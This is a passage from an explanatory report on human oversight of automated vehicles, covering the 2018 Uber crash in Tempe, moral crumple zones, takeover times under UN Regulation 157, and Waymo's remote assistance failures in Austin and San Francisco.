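| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
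| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; at 2.5 seconds, moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

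The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. The car would then brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

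Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it drove the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

This left Vasquez as the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2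 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

### The supervision of the supervisor

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 the company gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and no colleague was there to notice if the operator was using a phone.

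Uber prohibited phones and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, by which time she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

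Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software did not account for it.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In the oversight grid, operator control during use consisted of a trained person with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but that person was not watching the road and nobody was checking whether they were.

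When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes suggest that Uber could have removed much of the danger earlier.

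### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

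In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an operator can end up in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The human then appears to be at fault instead of the technology. Elish first posted the paper in April 2016, two years before the crash in Tempe.

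One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confused reaction, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. She also criticises how American authorities certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take control, so if the pilot then fails, they can only classify the failure as human error.

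Elish doesn't think every accident with an automated machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Its technicians couldn't tell that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they had a visible part.

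Tempe was such an accident. The police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. Only the backup driver faced criminal charges, although Uber had chosen the braking delay, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second person from the car.

But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal, and she had several seconds in which to do it. She was also breaking a rule that she had learned in training. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the test screen. Nor did the technology come out looking faultless, since the NTSB described its defects in detail and criticised Uber at length. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the prosecution better than the investigation. Vasquez was responsible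 for a good deal of what happened, but the criminal courts dealt with her share and nobody else's. (In 2025 a Florida jury put part of the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot on the manufacturer.)

### Why people stop watching

Even without a phone, Vasquez's job would have been difficult. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it needs, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, in simulated industrial monitoring and in aviation accidents. The better the system works, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. The NTSB summarized the research on this kind of monitoring by saying that "humans are very poor at this task".

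A safety driver whose car makes a dangerous mistake only once every few thousand miles has more reason to relax than one who must often correct a bad prototype. Reducing the number of errors can therefore make the remaining ones harder to catch, though the car may still be safer overall.

The same thing happens with cars on sale. The NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes of Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) used 103 interviews with ordinary users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. They excluded four interviews in German and analysed the other 99 against the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control.

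To assess tracking, they looked at whether four safety features behaved as Tesla described and whether drivers felt safe with them. Over 80 percent of the relevant mentions of lane keeping and blind spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Mentions of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. Some drivers said these features had prevented a crash, while others complained that they missed debris or caused "phantom braking", when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. A feature could also work as Tesla intended and still worry the driver, for example by keeping the car in its lane but very close to parked vehicles.

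To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine participants described driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 with one. Several rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just enough to register on the sensor. In 26 interviews, alertness depended on the driving mode. People were generally more watchful with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less, and relaxed with Autopilot on the motorway. One driver admitted no longer paying full attention on familiar roads.

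These counts don't show how common each habit is, because they come from open conversations rather than a survey, and the researchers recruited mainly through Tesla groups on social media. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. The software has changed since the interviews, but the link between trust and inattention matches the older research and probably doesn't depend on a particular version.

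The results on responsibility are harder to interpret. Nineteen participants agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility, and one expected to lose in court if he or she blamed Autopilot. Suryana and colleagues count this as moral awareness, one part of tracing. But their criteria come from Tesla's instructions, which assign responsibility to the driver. A driver can sincerely accept blame for a system while lacking the attention needed to control it, and such a driver could easily become a moral crumple zone.

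### How long it takes to take over

Level 3 automation is supposed to free drivers from constantly watching the road, but safety then depends heavily on how long they need to respond to a request to take over.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 people in a driving simulator. The participants either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and resumed control when the car prompted them in non-emergency conditions, like those of a car approaching its motorway exit. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the simulated speed as 70 mph (113 km/h) and the range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Participants who were reading took longer to resume control, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless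 cars crucial to safety* (2017) concluded that designers should consider the whole range of times, not only the average.

Two years later, a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined results from many such experiments. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, give figures for an analysis of 520 takeover cases that matches this one. The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. This average is much shorter than the time Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took, but many of the experiments involved urgent situations, in which people react faster. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time tend to take over quickly but perform poorly.

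Takeover times also depend on what researchers measure. Under the usual international definition, takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, but this movement is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 percent.

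Even this doesn't show that the driver understands the traffic. Someone who looks up from a film and stamps on the brake has taken over by either measure, but may not know whether a lorry is close behind. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) treats the return to stable driving as a separate phase, and describes an experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Other researchers found that drivers in certain situations could hardly stabilise the car, and recommended that the car stop automatically without asking for help.

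Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that suits every situation. They identified 23 factors that affect how long drivers need, including drowsiness, workload and what the driver was doing before the request. A minority of people usually need much longer than the average, so a limit based on the average would give them too little time. But a driver who gets a request very early may mistake it for a false alarm. They therefore propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. This is sensible in principle, but a system that overestimates the driver's readiness would shorten the time when the driver needs more.

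Some recent work has tested very short and very long warnings. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before, which is too little time for almost anyone to respond. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), people could sleep in a reclined seat in a simulator. The system woke them with a request that lasted 30 seconds and then stopped the car.

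### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, sets common rules for automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

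Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's screen in slow motorway traffic at 60 km/h when heavy rain starts to block the sensors' view.

1. **Transition demand.** The system asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must make the signal more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds.
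2. **Transition phase.** The car keeps driving while the driver puts the film aside. The driver normally has at least 10 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres. At 130 km/h it would cover 361 metres. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system checks for signs of attention, such as a gaze towards the road, before it switches itself off.
3. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h this takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres. After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre without waiting 10 seconds.

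If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself. It can't leave the emergency to the driver, as Uber's software did. The 10 seconds apply when the car can still drive safely for a little longer.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The system monitors signs such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed at least two of these signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep might therefore travel for about a minute before the car stops.

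A data recorder stores the time of each important event, including when the system was switched on or off, issued a transition demand, or began an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre. It must have room for at least 2,500 entries. An investigator can use them to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which largely fills the grid's technical cell for the phase after use. The investigator can't tell from the entries whether a driver who took the wheel had understood the situation.

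Ten seconds is several times the average in the meta-analysis but less than half the time Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver needed. Britain's Department for Transport also questioned whether it was enough. The automatic stop makes the choice more defensible, since a slow driver doesn't end up in a car that nobody is driving. But stopping is also dangerous, because drivers behind may not notice a stationary car in a motorway lane. A driver who hurries to prevent the stop may also take the wheel before understanding the traffic. The gaze check reduces this risk, but people can look at a road without understanding what is happening on it. Elish's criticism of autopilot certification applies to cars too, because a system can meet its specification and hand over on time but still leave the driver with a situation he or she can't manage.

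### Level 3 in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021. Drivers could use it at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable motorways, and Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. But the company left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class introduced in January 2026, after weak demand and high costs. China's industry ministry had approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing. Level 3 is legal in many countries in late 2026, but seems to have remained a niche between Level 2 cars and robotaxis.

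Google had abandoned this kind of shared driving years before because, Elish reports, its self-driving programme decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing the most difficult situations back to a person in the car. The programme became Waymo, whose robotaxis get human help through remote assistance instead.

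## Driverless cars and remote assistance, 2020 to 2026

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software can't resolve a situation, such as a lane half closed by cones. Instead, a person in an office, perhaps on another continent, looks through its cameras and advises it. Driverless services began to spread in 2020, when Waymo opened its robotaxis around Phoenix, Arizona, to the general public. By February 2026 the company had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities by August, so both figures have probably grown since.

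Remote assistance largely avoids the problem of the inattentive backup driver, since nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. But the software determines when a person gets involved. Waymo's assistants see a car only after it sends a request, and it sends none if the software misjudges a scene without detecting any uncertainty. Operator control during use, the middle cell of the oversight grid, therefore depends on how reliably the software detects its own uncertainty.

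### From request to answer

Seven companies described their remote assistance methods in letters to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other companies were May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Most of their systems work broadly the same way, and Waymo's is the best documented.

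Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't work out which lane the cones close, so it sends a question, which Waymo's system passes to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. The average time between request and advice is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. While it waits, the software keeps working on the problem, and by Waymo's account resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies.

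Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. Others require the remote assistant to answer a yes-or-no question or mark a lane as closed. In the hardest cases, the assistant proposes a path, which may take the car somewhere it would normally avoid, such as a private driveway. Motional's cars stop and send the assistant a plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as making two lane changes to get around a jam at a drop-off point. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent by early 2026 because its cars got better at avoiding them.

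All seven companies say the car can reject advice. The software compares the advice with what the sensors show at the moment the car acts. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant proposes a path, and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter that path. The check suits proposed paths because the sensors can detect obstacles. It offers less protection against a wrong answer to a factual question, because the software sends such a question only after failing to determine the answer itself.

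If the connection fails, the vehicles fall back on a minimal risk condition. Aurora's lorries, for example, pull off the motorway, and Waymo's cars drive on until they find a suitable place to stop. But if the connection works and every assistant is busy, a Waymo car that has requested confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an assistant responds, possibly in a traffic lane.

### Where advice ends and driving begins

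Six of the seven companies say they don't use remote driving, in which a distant person operates the car's controls. Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, permits it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator must first try all the milder options, including nudging the car a short distance, changing its destination and restarting its systems. The operator can then take control only if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and can drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says it allows this because a car stuck in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for the company's field staff or the emergency services.

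That wait can be serious. Around the start of March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained employees move a stopped car out of the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road by prompting it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

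The companies conclude that the car is always, or in Tesla's case nearly always, the driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, disagrees. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. If so, it matters a good deal who they are and how they qualify. The companies are right that an assistant doesn't brake for a child who runs into the road, but assistants sometimes make a driver's slower decisions, such as whether the law allows the car to pass a stopped vehicle.

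### Senator Markey's investigation

Senator Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026, and his office sent follow-up questions. His office published the results on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report relies on what the companies chose to say, and Markey's staff didn't inspect any control rooms or measure any delays.

Every company refused to say how often its cars need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because so many requests resolve themselves. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. A regulator could address this objection by defining a session. The companies may also fear the publicity. Koopman recalls in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that it was "something of a scandal"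 when the robotaxi company Cruise turned out to need frequent human intervention, although other companies needed it too. Without the rates, outsiders can't calculate how close a company's staff are to being overwhelmed.

Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of them worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision. The other companies require a US licence, apart from a few Motional assistants who couldn't obtain one because of a disability. Markey considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one. Six months of good training in American road rules might well be worth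 more than an old American licence, but the only public evidence of the quality of Waymo's training is the company's own account and one audit it commissioned.

The report also compares latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant:

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 for assistants in the US, 250 for those abroad (medians) |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
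| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 in the worst case |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, to show that such delays are risky. A remote driver steers by video, and at 30 mph (48 km/h) a car travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the driver corrects its course from a position it has already left. An assistant who tells a waiting car which lane is closed doesn't have this problem. The staff concede that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, so the 300-millisecond figure can't show that Waymo's 250-millisecond delay is nearly unsafe.

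Markey had asked for the time from a car's request until a person begins to deal with it, which is more useful, but most of the figures he received cover only the transmission. If an assistant needs 10 seconds to study a scene and reply, the extra 100 milliseconds each way to the Philippines add 2 percent. The 10 seconds matter more because the scene can change in that time. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) gives an example of latency in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video but had already turned red. Old information can mislead an adviser as well as a remote driver, and the software has to catch the error.

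Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. Markey's office (2026) also announced a bill that would set standards for latency, qualifications, location and reporting.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Markey's strongest evidence that cars can follow bad advice was an incident at a school bus stop in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

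An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed, and nobody was hurt.

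The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant's answer was wrong. The assistant may have misread the video, and Waymo assesses its assistants on how quickly they handle requests as well as on accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures, but neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines. The Waymo car was standing still and the bus kept its stop arms out, so pictures a quarter of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

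The car could reject the assistant's advice, but that didn't help. It had stopped correctly and asked the question that determined whether it had to stay stopped. Once the assistant answered "No", the software had no obstacle in its path and apparently no other reason to wait. A human check can make a cautious system less safe if the system treats the answer as final. A safer design might have required a second assistant to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus, or kept the car stopped until the bus moved.

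The records established the question, the answer and the assistant's location, information that would help many forums investigating this kind of failure. They also make it easy to trace the mistake to one person. Waymo says it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. That deals with the individual, but the way the software uses answers also needs attention. Otherwise, the assistant could become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

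Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses, and the company had already recalled its software in December over the problem. The NTSB also investigated another pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In September 2026 the NTSB still described its information on the January case as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

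Remote staff can also do things the car can't. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The San Francisco power cut

In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had trouble getting answers from remote assistants in time, whereas the Austin assistant had answered promptly but wrongly. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

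Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

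Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times.

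According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

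Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars waited for confirmation, as Waymo had designed them to, but that design only works if confirmation comes quickly. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Lost connections may have added to the delays, although in its filing Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

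Once the cars had stopped, some blocked others. According to an analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. An assistant who helps cars in the order of their requests might correctly answer a request from a car that still can't move because another robotaxi is blocking it.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that managers can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests. On 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later in its written answers. At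 a city hearing in March, it still wouldn't say how long cars had obstructed traffic or how many assistants it had for its fleet.

### How many cars one person can help

Waymo's published totals of about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars work out to an average of roughly 43 cars per assistant. The rest of this example uses invented numbers because the companies keep the real ones secret.

Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If every car drives for an hour between requests, the fleet sends about 50 requests a minute and keeps only 25 assistants busy. All 70 would be busy all the time if every car sent a request about every 21 minutes. A queue would form before that point, because requests arrive unevenly and not every assistant is certified for every type of request.

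Suppose the traffic lights fail in one city. The 800 cars there start to send a confirmation request after every 4 minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 still send one once an hour.

| Situation | Requests per minute, if answered at once | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every car asks after 60 minutes | 50 | 25 |
| Every car asks after 21 minutes | 140 | 70 |
| 800 cars ask after 4 minutes, the rest after 60 | 214 | 107 |
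| 800 cars ask after 20 minutes, the rest after 60 | 75 | 38 |

With 70 assistants on duty and work for 107, a queue builds up. It eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, this happens when a request takes about 3.6 minutes from start to finish. By then, about 380 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. About 120 cars in other cities, where the traffic lights work, are also waiting because they depend on the same assistants.

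The delay could easily be longer, because a stationary car obstructs others, which may then send requests too, and a crowded junction takes longer to judge than an empty one. It could also be shorter, because many real requests are resolved without help and 30 seconds may be too long for a simple yes or no. The last row of the table shows why Waymo's blackout marking is a sensible remedy. If the marking made the 800 cars send requests only after 20 minutes, 38 assistants would be enough. Calling in dozens of extra assistants at short notice would be much harder.

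Researchers who study how people control robots call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out". A common formula uses the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without help, and the interaction time, which is how long a person spends on it each time:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The 1 is added for the machine that the person is currently helping. With an interaction time of 30 seconds, a neglect time of 21 minutes gives a fan-out of 42 + 1 = 43, and a neglect time of 4 minutes gives 8 + 1 = 9. The same assistant could therefore look after 43 cars in the morning but only 9 after the lights went out.

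The formula relies on machines needing help at different times, so that a person can finish with one before the next request arrives. A power cut, flood or earthquake can make many of them need help at once. A company that hires enough staff for an average day may respond promptly for years and still fail during a disaster, when clear streets matter most. Human taxi drivers can also get stuck at a dead traffic light, but each can decide when to move without waiting for help from a shared staff of 70.

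### What military drone crews learned earlier

The US military dealt with many of these problems when it began operating drones remotely. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who is now a robotics professor at George Mason University, studied drone crews in their trailers for her doctorate. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Axios summarised in March 2026, she argued that robotaxi companies were repeating the military's early mistakes in five areas: communication delays, the design of controls, workload, training and emergency planning.

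Cummings's warning about delays applies more to remote driving than to remote advice. Military crews often flew their aircraft by hand from the other side of the world, whereas a car that drives itself is less sensitive to a short lag. She still thinks Waymo should move its assistants closer than the Philippines, and the yellow traffic light partly supports her view. But moving them would save a tenth of a second on each signal and wouldn't shorten the time they take to think.

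The design of controls matters most to companies that let people drive remotely. Confusing controls once led drone operators to shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies operate automated shuttle buses with ordinary video game controllers, and Cummings believes this can cause mode confusion, in which operators misjudge what state the machine is in. She considers it a factor in a recent shuttle crash in Orlando, Florida.

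Drone supervisors became overwhelmed when several aircraft needed them at once and bored when nothing happened. The same overload occurred in San Francisco. Boredom is less of a problem for Waymo's assistants, who answer one request after another instead of watching a car. Their difficulty is that they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, whereas a drone crew may have followed the same flight for hours.

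The military also changed its training once it understood what skills remote operators needed. No federal rules set qualifications for the people who assist driverless cars, though California has its own rules for remote staff. Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations.

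Her comparison is most useful for emergency planning, partly because cars and drones differ. A military drone that loses its link can fly to a safe area or land by itself. A car can stop, but on a narrow street it may block an ambulance. In July 2026, California congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

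## How authorities approve, watch and restrict driverless cars, 2021 to 2026

Remote assistants and the managers who review their mistakes all work for the company that runs the cars. An outside authority can decide whether the cars may drive, and it can investigate and punish the company afterwards, but it can do much less while the cars are driving. Since 2021, regulators have learned what goes on inside a robotaxi mainly from the company that runs it, and their oversight has worked better when someone else also had the evidence.

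### Permission to start

Under American federal law, manufacturers certify that their new car models meet federal safety standards and don't need government approval. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can press for a recall if a defect appears later. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and air bags but don't test how software drives. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The vehicle regulations database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a paper that NHTSA submitted to a UN working group in October 2026, with possible chapters on remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders.

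The states therefore decide whether driverless cars may operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of each kind of testing (500,000 for heavy lorries) before applying for commercial use, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

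For a car, the two stages add up to 100,000 miles, about as far as an American driver goes in seven or eight years. Most people drive that far without seriously injuring anyone, so a test of this length can reveal frequent faults but not rare, deadly ones. For those, the DMV depends on the safety case, a document in which the company explains why its operation is safe and gives evidence for each claim. For example, a company that claims its cars stop for school buses might have to show that the cameras recognise flashing lights in low sun and that a car stays stopped until the bus folds in its stop arms.

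The law firm Covington explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. NHTSA has only encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. The DMV may grant a commercial permit only if testing has convinced it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, so the department has a great deal of discretion.

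### Approval in Europe and at the United Nations

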